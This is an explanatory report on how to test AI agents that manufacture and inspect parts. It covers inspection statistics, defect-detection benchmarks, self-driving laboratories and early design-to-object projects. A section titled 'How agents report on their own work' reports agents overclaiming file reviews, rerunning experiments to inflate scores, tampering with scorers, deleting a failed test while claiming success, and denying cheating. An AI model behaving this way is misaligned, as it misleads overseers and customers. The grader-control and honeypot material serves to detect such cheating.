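FRAME would probably not inspect our bore reliably. It calculates each line's position from the arm's commanded speed. If the arm moves 0.1% faster than that, the bore's apparent length in the direction of travel changes by 0.022 mm, which is more than the whole tolerance. The circle fit also uses only the edge of the opening, so it would miss a bore that narrows further down. FRAME compares each measurement directly with the tolerance, without a guard band, so it would pass a reading of 22.019 mm.

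The division of labour between model and code is still a good one, and it resembles that of *MillBill*. Chen and colleagues also give a useful upper limit for the chance of passing a bad part:

P(false accept) ≤ γ + *Fδ* + *Rα*

Here γ is the chance of leaving out a requirement, δ is the chance of accepting the wrong face for a required surface, and α is the chance of passing a bad dimension that was checked in the right place. *F* and *R* are the numbers of surfaces and requirements. If the block has two surfaces and six requirements, and γ, δ and α are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the limit is 8%. A tester can measure the three error rates separately to see which one to reduce first.

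### Scratches, dents and other visible defects

A block can have perfect dimensions and still have a deep scratch in the bore. Most automated systems for finding such defects learn from pictures of good parts and flag anything unusual. For a long time, the standard test was MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials. The best systems now score almost perfectly on it.

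MVTec AD 2 is much harder. It has eight categories, each photographed under at least four lighting conditions. *SuperAD* (2025) describes some of the difficulties, including overlapping objects and mirror-like reflections from sheet metal.

In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) trained the same detector on two image collections, MVTec AD and MVTec AD 2. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random defective image gets a higher defect score than a random good one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2.

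We can use a detector's AUROC to estimate the share of defects it misses at a given false-alarm rate, if we assume that the scores of good and defective images follow normal curves of equal width. If a factory accepts false alarms on 5% of good parts, a detector with an AUROC of 99.7% misses about 1% of the defective ones, and a detector with an AUROC of 63.4% misses about 88%. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the second detector is nearly useless as the only inspector.

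It was also poor at marking where the defects were. On a score that counts only settings that flag at most 5% of the good pixels, it got 34.5% on a hidden test set and 28.5% when the lighting varied. *SuperAD* reports higher averages on the same kind of score for two well-known methods, 58.7% for EfficientAD and 53.8% for PatchCore, though both scored below 30% on the hardest categories.

Image size may be part of the problem. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) lists the images in MVTec AD 2 as between 1,056 and 4,224 pixels across, and Liang and Osorio Rivera shrank them to 392. At that size, a picture of our whole block has one pixel for every 0.15 mm, so a fine scratch would almost disappear. The 2025 paper's own benchmark varies the camera angle and uses ten lighting arrangements. This seems sensible for machined aluminium, where a scratch can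 be obvious from one side and invisible from another.

A workshop making its first bearing block also has no pictures of good blocks to train a model on. A general model that can compare the surface with the drawing would suit this case better, but the tester would still have to measure how often it missed planted scratches.

### Knowing whether the part is good

Making a good part and recognising one are separate abilities. Suppose one agent makes 100 blocks, of which 80 are good, and reports that all 100 are good. A second agent makes only 60 good blocks out of 100, but it accepts all 60 and rejects 38 of the 40 bad ones. The first agent's customer receives 20 bad blocks in 100, while the second's receives 2 in 62. A customer would probably prefer the second agent, although it wastes more aluminium.

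The measure of the second ability is the false acceptance rate:

false acceptance rate = bad parts the agent reports as good / all bad parts

The first agent's false acceptance rate is 100% and the second's is 5%. An agent could get a rate of zero by rejecting everything, so the tester should also report the share of good parts the agent rejects and separately count the parts it leaves undecided. Even a low rate matters over a long run, because the bad parts that get through accumulate.

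As with crashes, measuring how often an agent accepts bad parts takes many trials. Even after an agent correctly rejects 60 bad blocks in a row, its true error rate on bad blocks could be almost 5%. Chen and colleagues got more test cases without making defective parts. They had the agent inspect each part twice, once against a specification it met and once with one limit moved so that the part failed. They counted a success only if both verdicts were right, so an agent that always answers "pass" gets half of the inspections right but none of the pairs.

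### How agents report on their own work

So far we have assumed that the agent tries to report what it measured. Tests on software and research tasks suggest that this isn't always true.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, some of which contained planted defects. All the files fitted within the models' memory limits, and reading a single distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. Across 1,140 runs with 12 models, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

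The inspection equivalent is a report with a tick next to a dimension that nobody measured. A tester who has the CMM's log can easily detect this without judging what the agent intended. For example, if the agent reports the bore's squareness but the machine touched only one circle of points inside it, the agent can't have measured squareness.

Epoch AI found a different problem when it asked agents to invent a new method for training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had little success and started repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out. The transcripts show that both models knew the repeats would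 inflate their scores.

An agent could do the same with a micrometer. If a bad bore has a true diameter of 22.023 mm and measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.002 mm, a single reading has about a 16% chance of falling within the tolerance. Reporting the smallest of ten readings raises that chance to 82%. The guard band reduces the 82% to about 1%. FRAME's rule of repeating a scan only when the scan is faulty would prevent the problem.

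The newest models seem to cheat less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

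| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). They are averages over software tasks, and an agent could behave better or worse at a measuring machine.

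Rates also depend heavily on the situation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2%. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported that it had converted the tests. Rates are much higher on cybersecurity challenges, where models may be able to find the answer somewhere. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that models passed 41.5% of such tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

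Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the grader has to control

The grader must control the gauge, the part's identity and the data. These controls are needed even if a model cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred, because they also guard against honest mistakes. An agent that misreads the tolerance on the drawing will probably make the same mistake when it inspects the block, and so report a wrong result in good faith. Measuring a finished bore independently costs very little compared with making it.

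Control of the gauge matters because small changes to its settings are hard to notice. A CMM adds the diameter of the stylus ball to the distance the ball travels across the bore. If someone enters a ball diameter that is 0.010 mm too large, the CMM reports a bad bore of 21.995 mm as 22.005 mm, and the bore passes even with the guard band. The grader can catch this error by measuring a steel ring of known diameter before and after the block.

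Checking identity means establishing which block reached the inspector. An agent that submits the best of five blocks has a different success rate from an agent that makes only one, and a block from last week or from a shop is no evidence that the agent succeeded. The grader should count the blanks and number them on a face that the program leaves uncut. Every blank then has to come back as a finished block, a reject or scrap.

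The contact points from the coordinate measuring machine (CMM) should go directly to storage that the agent can read but not change, and the grader's own software should calculate the diameter. The raw data are also useful in good-faith disagreements, such as the dispute over which materials the automated laboratory A-Lab had made.

The agent can still measure its work with its own micrometer or a probe in the machine, because it needs readings to correct the next cut. It should submit a verdict on each block before it learns the grader's result, so that the tester can calculate the agent's false acceptance rate.

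The tester can also look for cheating directly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in software tasks so that a script can detect when an agent takes one. For the bearing block, the tester could leave an old inspection report in the agent's files that lists a bore diameter of 22.0113 mm. If the agent reports that value and its micrometer's log contains no such reading, the agent almost certainly copied the number.

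## What automated laboratories have shown

When an agent uses its own measurements to decide what to make next, one wrong reading can spoil every later attempt. Self-driving laboratories have the longest record of working this way. They combine robots and instruments with software that chooses the experiments. Most of them make chemicals or materials, but one at Boston University prints solid parts and crushes them.

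### Choosing the next experiment

Automated laboratories usually aim to find the best settings when there are too many combinations to try them all. *The Future of Material Scientists in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that an exhaustive search is impractical even with a few settings and a coarse grid. Four settings with ten values each require 10,000 experiments, and eleven settings require 100 billion.

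Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to pick the next experiment. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested design. It assumes that similar designs give similar results, with a similarity of

*ρ* = exp(−*d*²/2)

where *d* is the distance between two designs, on a scale that the model learns from the data.

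Suppose the model initially predicts that any printed part will absorb 20 joules (J) before it fails, with a standard deviation of 10 J. The first part absorbs 40 J. If we ignore measurement error, the model now predicts that another design will absorb 20 + 20*ρ* joules, with a standard deviation of 10√(1 − *ρ*²). At a distance of 1, that is 32 J with a standard deviation of 8 J. At a distance of 3, the first result barely changes the prediction, which stays at about 20 J with a standard deviation of about 10 J.

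The software also needs a rule for choosing. A popular one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a design would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI = (*μ* − *b*)Φ(*z*) + *σ*φ(*z*), with *z* = (*μ* − *b*)/*σ*

Here *b* is the best result so far, *μ* and *σ* are the model's prediction and uncertainty, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve. With a best result of 40 J, three candidates might compare like this:

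| Design | Prediction | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 J | 1 J | 1.08 J |
| B | 38 J | 6 J | 1.53 J |
| C | 28 J | 8 J | 0.23 J |

The rule picks B because B has a fair chance of beating the record by a lot, even though the model predicts that it will fall short. A rule that used only the predictions would pick A. A maximum variance rule, which always tests the most uncertain design, would pick C. If B then absorbs only 35 J, the model lowers its predictions for similar designs, and A is probably the next design tested.

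### BEAR and its crushed shells

*A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design* (Gongora, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Boston system, BEAR. Five 3D printers stand around a robot arm, which moves each finished part to a scale and then to a machine that crushes it. The software calculates the part's toughness (the energy it absorbed) and chooses the next design. Each of the first parts had two round plates held apart by twisted hollow columns. The designs differed only in the number, radius, wall thickness and twist angle of the columns.

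For comparison, the team first had the system print 600 designs from a regular grid, three times each. When BEAR chose its own designs, it matched the toughness of the best grid design after 12 hours and 32 prints, and had found a tougher one after 24 hours and 64 prints. The claim of an almost 60-fold saving is based on needing 32 prints instead of 1,800.

That figure somewhat overstates the saving. Counting each grid design once reduces it to about 19-fold, and a grid is a weak baseline. BEAR chose the first 32 prints with the maximum variance rule and switched to expected improvement only after 12 hours. Six separate campaigns of 100 prints give stronger evidence. Gongora and colleagues printed ten copies of the best design from each campaign, and five of the six designs beat the grid's best.

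A later version of BEAR had a much larger search space. Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*, report 25,387 experiments on thin-walled shells in seven plastics, with 11 numbers defining each shape. The aim was to absorb as much energy as possible without passing on a damaging force, as a helmet should. The measure was

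*K* = (1/*σₜ*) ∫ *σ* d*ε*, from *ε* = 0 to *εₜ*

where *σ* is the stress, *ε* is the fraction of its height by which the shell has been crushed, *σₜ* is the highest stress allowed, and *εₜ* is the point at which the stress first exceeds it. A shell that pushed back at exactly the limit until it was 75% crushed, and then went solid, would score 75%.

BEAR's best shell scored 75.2%, above the previous record of 71.8%, held by balsa wood. But the highest of thousands of noisy results is usually partly luck, and further prints of the same shell averaged 73.1%. Another design averaged 73.3% over 15 prints, so BEAR did beat balsa, though by less than its best single result suggests.

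BEAR ran without anyone choosing individual experiments, apart from rare exceptions, but people kept changing how it worked. Snapp and colleagues describe three of these changes in detail:

| Before experiment | What people noticed | What they changed | Best score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | A low score could have several causes | Gave the software each shell's best efficiency and the stress at which it occurred | 45% to 55% |
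| 15,678 | Many shells had the right weight but the wrong height | Cooled plastic shells before removing them | 60% to 68% |
| 17,730 | The model underestimated the best shells | Based its predictions on results close to the best design | 70.6% to 75.2% |

The jumps after these changes add up to 22.6 of the 30.2 points BEAR gained after reaching 45%. Some of that gain would probably have come without them, but Snapp and colleagues say large jumps usually followed either a human change or a lucky choice by the software.

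The second change is the most relevant to a workshop. BEAR had been heating the print bed after each print so that the shell would come off easily, and the force of removal could bend the warm plastic. The software could choose only the shape and the material, so it could not have fixed this. Similarly, an agent that can change a tool offset but not the force of the vice could not fix the problem if the vice were squeezing the bearing block out of shape.

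Boston University's *A Self-Driving Lab* describes BEAR as running continuously since 2021. Snapp and colleagues report that experiments were running about 60% of the time, and that 13,250 of them, or 52%, gave valid data. If valid and invalid experiments took equally long, BEAR spent about 31% of the time producing valid data. It still did a large amount of unattended work, typically running 50 experiments a day.

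### A-Lab's disputed materials

BEAR's measurement was simple because a testing machine records force and distance directly. A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, had the much harder task of identifying what it had made.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory that tries to make compounds that calculations predict to be stable. For each compound, models trained on published recipes propose up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine. The crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, and software compares the resulting peaks with those of known and predicted structures. If the target compound makes up less than half of the product, another algorithm uses the reactions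 seen so far to suggest a better recipe.

The original paper reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that doubts emerged within days. In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials was new. They examined the 36 products classed as full successes, two of which had needed human help, and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

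- In 18 cases, the calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one very poorly, often missing strong peaks.
- In 8, the structure used for the fit was different from the predicted one.
- In 24, nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted regular arrangement, and a known version with a random arrangement already existed.
- In 3, the compound was already in the main database of crystal structures.

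A compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen illustrates the third error. The predicted structure had the magnesium and nickel atoms in a regular arrangement, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured X-ray pattern had no such peak. The spacing of the atoms also matched a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel, a kind of mixture chemists have studied for years. The spacing is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in A-Lab's product it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first to the second.

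X-rays sometimes can't show whether the atoms in a material are arranged regularly or randomly. Tin and antimony, for example, scatter X-rays almost equally, so regular and random arrangements of the two look nearly identical. One of A-Lab's claimed discoveries contained tin, antimony and lead. Leeman and colleagues identify it as a probable variant of Naples yellow, a family of pigments that goes back to ancient Egypt.

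Their own analysis was limited because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they didn't present their fits as final. But anyone who claims that a material is new has to rule out known materials.

The formal reply took until January 2026. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers checked the new analysis, and the corrected paper reports 36 successes out of 57 targets. (These are not the same 36 products that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

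The two sides counted different things, so they disagree less than it seems from their numbers. In the corrected paper, a product counts as a success whether its atoms are in the predicted order or partly random, so a known mixture can count. There is therefore decent evidence that A-Lab can make a requested compound more often than not, though often with a lot of by-product, but no good evidence that it discovered dozens of new compounds.

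The main lesson for fabrication is that running unattended is no evidence that a system's measurements are right. A-Lab's robots worked for 17 days, and misidentifying a powder didn't stop them. A-Lab used the same X-ray analysis to guide the next recipe and to produce its main result, so there was no independent inspection to catch mistakes. Fitting a different structure from the predicted one to the X-ray data is like measuring a bore at 22.030 mm and then changing the drawing to allow up to 22.040 mm.

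The mistake has also been slow to disappear. *Machine Learning-Empowered Electromagnetic Wave Absorbing Materials*, a 2026 review, still credits A-Lab with 41 novel materials.

An AI agent now interprets A-Lab's results and proposes the next experiments, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. This weakness seems common. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Chemspeed, 2026) notes that robots in most self-driving laboratories handle objects without detecting or correcting errors as they happen. LIRA uses a vision-language model to find objects, inspect them for errors and help the robot adapt.

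### Laboratories that use language models

In 2023, Coscientist, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early demonstration that a language model could get from a written request to a real chemical reaction. It used GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals and write code for a liquid-handling robot, which carried out two well-known types of reaction. The tasks were simple and had known answers, and people moved the plates between instruments by hand.

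The largest experiment since then connected OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have replaced, to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein without living cells. The process mixes DNA, the contents of broken-up bacteria (the lysate) and many chemicals. GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells, and each plate tested up to 78 recipes four times. Robots filled and incubated the plates and measured how brightly the wells glowed. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

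OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes six rounds of experiments over six months, which tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published one, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5 did several things that ordinary Bayesian optimisation can't. It noted that results from identical wells had a typical spread of more than 40%, and Ginkgo's staff then changed the stock solutions, which reduced the median spread to 17%. With BEAR, people had to notice the bent shells themselves. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 extra ingredients, several of which ended up in the best recipes.

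GPT-5 made few serious mistakes in its designs, partly because software checked every plate against the laboratory's rules before the robots ran it. Only 2 of 480 plates had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 changed a fixed volume and overfilled the wells. In the other, an error in converting nanolitres to microlitres left only two sugars in the wells. Both errors passed the software checks. Similarly, the equivalent check for a bearing block would reject a program with a missing tool or an impossible speed, but it could miss a wrong bore diameter.

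People did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions the machines followed, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and ran some of the final tests by hand. Between the third and fourth rounds, they also improved the lysate and the DNA, and GPT-5 got access to the internet, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous best recipe. Results then improved sharply, but because these changes happened together, it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

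The 40% saving has the same problem, because Smith and colleagues compare their recipes with published figures for an older recipe, which came from a different laboratory with different lysate. Running the old recipe with Ginkgo's materials would have been a fairer test. A comparison with a conventional optimiser, using the same number of plates, would have shown what the language model added.

The loop was also optimising a slightly different process from the one behind the headline result. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in 2 ml tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture. Another recipe made the same amount in the tubes but 0.72 in the wells. A workshop could make a similar mistake by tuning its cuts on machinable wax and then switching to aluminium.

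OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, six reached levels visible in a standard test.

Other new systems automate more of the handling. *The Mobile Robotic Process Chemist* (Brass, Veeramani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves between a chemical reactor and an analysis instrument and cleans the reactor between runs. Its yields and purity match a human chemist's. The robot can use the same equipment as people with few changes, which would be valuable in a workshop full of existing machines.

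### Which measures carry over to making parts

Researchers commonly judge these laboratories by their degree of autonomy, operating time, throughput, precision and acceleration over a baseline. Some of these measures suit fabrication, but others could be quite misleading.

Ratings of a laboratory's autonomy usually depend on who chooses, runs and interprets each experiment. BEAR scores highly because its software chose nearly every shell. But such ratings give little weight to the people who redesigned the process between experiments, and their changes preceded most of BEAR's later progress. A workshop test therefore also needs to count human interventions per good part.

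Operating time carries over directly as the unattended time described earlier, with the clock stopping at the first bad part.

Throughput depends heavily on the task. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes two more examples: a robot that searched for a better catalyst for making hydrogen and one that tuned the growth of eye cells from stem cells.

| Laboratory | Experiments | Period | Average per day |
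|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | over 36,000 recipes | 6 months | about 200 |
| Hydrogen catalyst robot | nearly 700 | 8 days | nearly 90 |
| BEAR, later version | 25,387 | several years | about 50 when running |
| A-Lab | 353 recipes | 17 days | 21 |
| Stem cell robot | 143 conditions | 111 days | 1.3 |

The slowest of these may well have been the most useful per experiment. It was slow because cells take a long time to grow, but it improved its quality score by 88% over the best manual results. These rates also rely on handling that hardly changes from one experiment to the next. BEAR's printers build every shell as one continuous wall, so the shells don't need to be clamped in a vice or turned over. A workshop has to set up separately for each new part, so its throughput on one part is a poor guide to its throughput on a variety of parts.

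Precision matters even more in a workshop than in a laboratory. When Gongora and colleagues printed one design 240 times, its toughness had a standard deviation of 12.8% of the mean. A laboratory can tolerate this variation because the average of ten prints is uncertain by only about 4%. Averaging doesn't help a customer who needs ten bearing blocks. If five bores are 0.03 mm too large and five are 0.03 mm too small, all ten blocks are unusable even though the average bore is the right size.

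Acceleration is the hardest measure to carry over. The basic formula is

acceleration = experiments the baseline needs / experiments the loop needs

but published figures use very different baselines. BEAR's factor of almost 60 compares numbers of prints with a grid search. Sisson's figure for A-Lab, roughly 100 times a human researcher, is about speed. Brass and colleagues estimate that one robot with several reactors could exceed a human chemist's weekly output by a factor of 12, based on the timing of its runs. None of these says how quickly an agent would learn to make a new part. If a customer orders ten blocks, a loop that needs 32 attempts to find good settings is useless, however many attempts a grid would need. The number of blocks scrapped before the first good one would be more informative.

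BEAR's goal also differed from a workshop's, because it could avoid shapes that were hard to make. If a shell came out too malformed to test, the software marked the design as unprintable and avoided it. A workshop has to make the 22 mm bore because the customer needs it. A laboratory's success rate on designs it chose itself is therefore weak evidence that it could make a part someone else specified.

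The methods fit much better when a workshop makes thousands of identical blocks and wants to make them faster. Each block is then an experiment in which the workshop can vary the feed and spindle speed. The rule for choosing the next settings has to account for the tolerance, for example by multiplying the expected time saved by the chance that the bore will be good. Settings that should save 10 seconds but have only a 50% chance of a good bore score 5. Settings that should save 6 seconds with a 95% chance score 5.7, so the workshop tries them first. Following this rule may still mean taking too much risk when a scrapped block costs far more than a few seconds of machine time, so the workshop would also want to set a minimum chance of a good bore.

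## Attempts at the whole chain so far

A few projects in 2026 started with a person's request and ended with a physical object. Unlike BEAR, they could not avoid shapes that were hard to make. Other projects stopped at a simulated object, which is cheaper to make and easier to grade.

### OpenAI's device

The widest-ranging attempt is OpenAI's device for talking to Codex, which two employees and GPT-6 Astra designed in under a week. According to 凤凰网, the aim was to test whether Astra could create a device without anyone editing the design directly. The model worked out what the device should do and based its look on games, toys and a recent OpenAI collaboration with the keyboard maker Work Louder. It also chose the electronic components, fitted the circuit board and its supports inside the case, and wrote the firmware (the software that runs on the device).

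These pieces depend on one another, so the project was harder than a set of separate design tasks. A circuit board that is 1 mm too long won't fit in the case, even if the board and the case each pass every check on their own.

The rule against direct edits still leaves people a lot of influence. An employee who types "move the button 3 mm to the left" hasn't edited the file but has made a design decision. In a strict test, that message would count as an intervention unless the rules had assigned such decisions to people in advance.

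It's also unclear how much the engineers changed. 凤凰网 reports that the design still had to go through the rounds of review and changes required for production. But Parolari (2026), in *OpenAI puso a GPT-6 y Astra a diseñar un dispositivo electrónico*, reports that engineers had already adapted the design over several rounds. If they did so before the manufacturer built the prototypes, the prototypes are partly their work. 凤凰网's account is probably more reliable, since Parolari also treats GPT-6 and Astra as two separate models.

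Neither report says how many designs Astra tried, what share of the prototypes worked, or how much the project cost, and neither includes measurements of the prototypes. Astra could have made one attempt or fifty in the week. The project is good evidence that Astra can produce a design that leads to a working prototype, but it doesn't show how often this would happen or whether the parts matched their drawings.

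In a smaller experiment, Astra did the physical work itself. Williams describes how an OpenAI robotics employee gave it a cheap robot arm and paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture. Williams found the results astonishingly good after five iterations. But a painting has no tolerances, so a brushstroke 1 mm out of place does no harm.

### Four rockets and a safety officer

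*RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps hobbyists design 3D-printed rockets, and is much more open about what people did. The users set the requirements, and the agent designed the rockets, simulated their flights and wrote CAD programs for the parts. People guided the agent throughout and drew some of the parts in other software.

People also did all the physical work. They ran the printers, filled cracks with epoxy, adjusted parts that didn't fit and assembled the rockets. The agent could prepare files for the printers, but the team did this by hand because a failed print might have made them miss the launch date (one part took four days to print).

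A range safety officer inspected each rocket before its flight in May 2026, and the team made the changes the officer suggested. All four rockets flew stably, and two came back fit to fly again. The two that carried altimeters reached 276 m and 479 m, or 81% and 84% of the heights the agent's simulations had predicted.

Pak and colleagues take these heights as a sign that simulation and reality agree, but the agreement is fairly rough. Both rockets fell short of their simulated heights by a similar amount, so the simulation may overestimate height in general, though two flights are too few to tell. The rocket that performed best also had the most human involvement, so its success is weak evidence of what the agent could do alone.

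One of the rockets was the 38th version its builder had produced with the system. The reports on OpenAI's device don't include this kind of figure. It matters because a success on the 38th version means something quite different from a success on the first, even if most of the earlier versions existed only as files.

A flight tests the whole assembly. The equivalent for the bearing block would be to press in a bearing, bolt the block to its frame and run the shaft. This test is useful, but the shaft might well run smoothly for an afternoon even if the bore measured 22.023 mm, which is outside its tolerance. Pak and colleagues report no dimensional measurements of the printed parts, so readers can't tell how many met their specifications.

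### Objects that exist only in software

In *LMBuild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 AI systems on 200 objects without physically making any of them. The agent gets only the name of an object, such as a wheelchair, and a picture of it. Without help, it must take parts from a catalogue or create its own, put them together, and specify the joints, materials and order of assembly. Software grades the result using geometric rules, simulated movements and the judgements of other AI models.

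The strongest models built solid objects that mostly didn't work. All scores are out of 100:

| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parts overlap | 95.9 | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| Object is stable | 86.7 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Necessary parts are present | 45.3 | 44.9 | 44.2 |
| Joints allow the right movements | 41.7 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| Object works in simulation | 19.2 | 22.1 | 20.8 |

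(The paper's text puts the best scores for working in simulation in the mid-30s, but the highest in its main results is 22.1.)

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of helping the agents. In one, the agents could revise their work up to three times, using pictures and a list of faults such as collisions, loose parts and missing functions. This improved overall results by only about 2%. In the other, the request described what the object had to do, which raised the score for working in simulation by 12 points.

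So a large part of the difficulty was working out what the user wanted. For the bearing block, "Make a block that holds this bearing" is a much harder request than a drawing marked "22 H7", because the agent has to know that the bearing needs a close fit. Testers should therefore publish the exact wording of the request with any score they report.

MARB's *How well can AI assemble a machine?* tested machine assembly without requiring any part design. Three AI workflows received CAD models of about 100 parts, a picture of the finished machine (the two-metre frame of an open-source 3D printer), and a short list of design constraints, but no instructions on the order of assembly. All three placed every part, but none of the results was buildable.

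| Workflow | Attempts | Time | Median gap error | Parts turned correctly | Median position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, CadQuery | 9 | 49 min | 0.0 mm | 51% | 50 mm |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Fusion | 12 | 34 min | 2.0 mm | 47% | 48 mm |
| GPT-5 Codex, CadQuery | 1 | 13 min | 7.8 mm | 69% | 47 mm |

The gap error compares the space between neighbouring parts with the intended space, which is zero for parts bolted together. The position error measures how far a part is from where it should be relative to its neighbours. The first workflow had a typical gap error of zero but a typical position error of 50 mm. This is possible because two beams can touch at the wrong point along their length.

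All three workflows made beams overlap where they should have met end to end, and the checking software detected this. They also turned the vertical posts the wrong way, but the software's pass/fail checks missed the error because those checks confirm only that every part is present, no parts overlap and nothing is loose. MARB reports this gap and a plan to add an orientation check.

The result covers one machine, and newer models have replaced all those tested. Both the checker and the reference solution come from MARB, and the checker was first developed around CadQuery, which may have favoured two of the three workflows. The two Claude runs cost roughly $68 and $174, so repeating the test with current models would be cheap compared with building the frame.

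BuilderBench adds a simulated robot arm that has to build the structure. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach) describes more than 50 tasks in which an agent stacks cubes with 40 mm sides. The agent gets the target position of each cube, and the simulator checks whether the cubes reach those positions and stay there. Models available in March 2026 solved some easy tasks with as many as nine cubes but failed the hard ones.

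One of the hard tasks needs only three cubes, two side by side on top of a third. If all three are parallel, the centre of each upper cube is directly above an edge of the lower one, so the slightest push tips it off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach 28 mm from its centre, past the centres of the upper cubes at 20 mm. Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts and wrote itself notes after each, but never tried turning the lower cube.

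In another task, Opus 4.6 kept knocking cubes out of place, mainly because it was trying to put cubes where others already stood. It concluded instead that one way of gripping them was inaccurate. Ghugare and colleagues criticise it more for never testing this explanation than for getting it wrong.

In a workshop, an agent with that habit could blame a worn cutter for an error caused by heat, and spoil the next block too. Measuring the cutter or the block's temperature first would take a minute. Newer models may be better at this, but to find out, a tester would have to include faults with more than one plausible cause.

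### Parts that somebody measured

The closest thing to an inspected part comes from a machining course. *Impact of AI-assisted Computer-Aided Manufacturing Interfaces on Engineering Students' CNC Programming Skills* (Lesser and Ghazinejad, 2026) describes an unfinished study at the University of California, San Diego, that aims to measure uplift, or how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it.

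All the students had taken a short machining course. One group used CloudNC's software to generate toolpaths, and the other created them by hand with help from video tutorials. A staff member checked every program for safety, and the students then cut their parts on a real milling machine.

Course staff inspected the parts with gauges and a laser scanner, and by pressing a bearing into a bore. The tightest dimension on the first part was the width of a pocket, with a permitted range of about 0.10 mm, nearly five times that of our block's bore. On one part that received full marks, about 75% of the surface was within 0.037 mm of the design. If opposite walls of a bore were each off by that much, its diameter could be off by 0.074 mm. That is more than the permitted range for our block's bore, so a scan like this could not verify the block.

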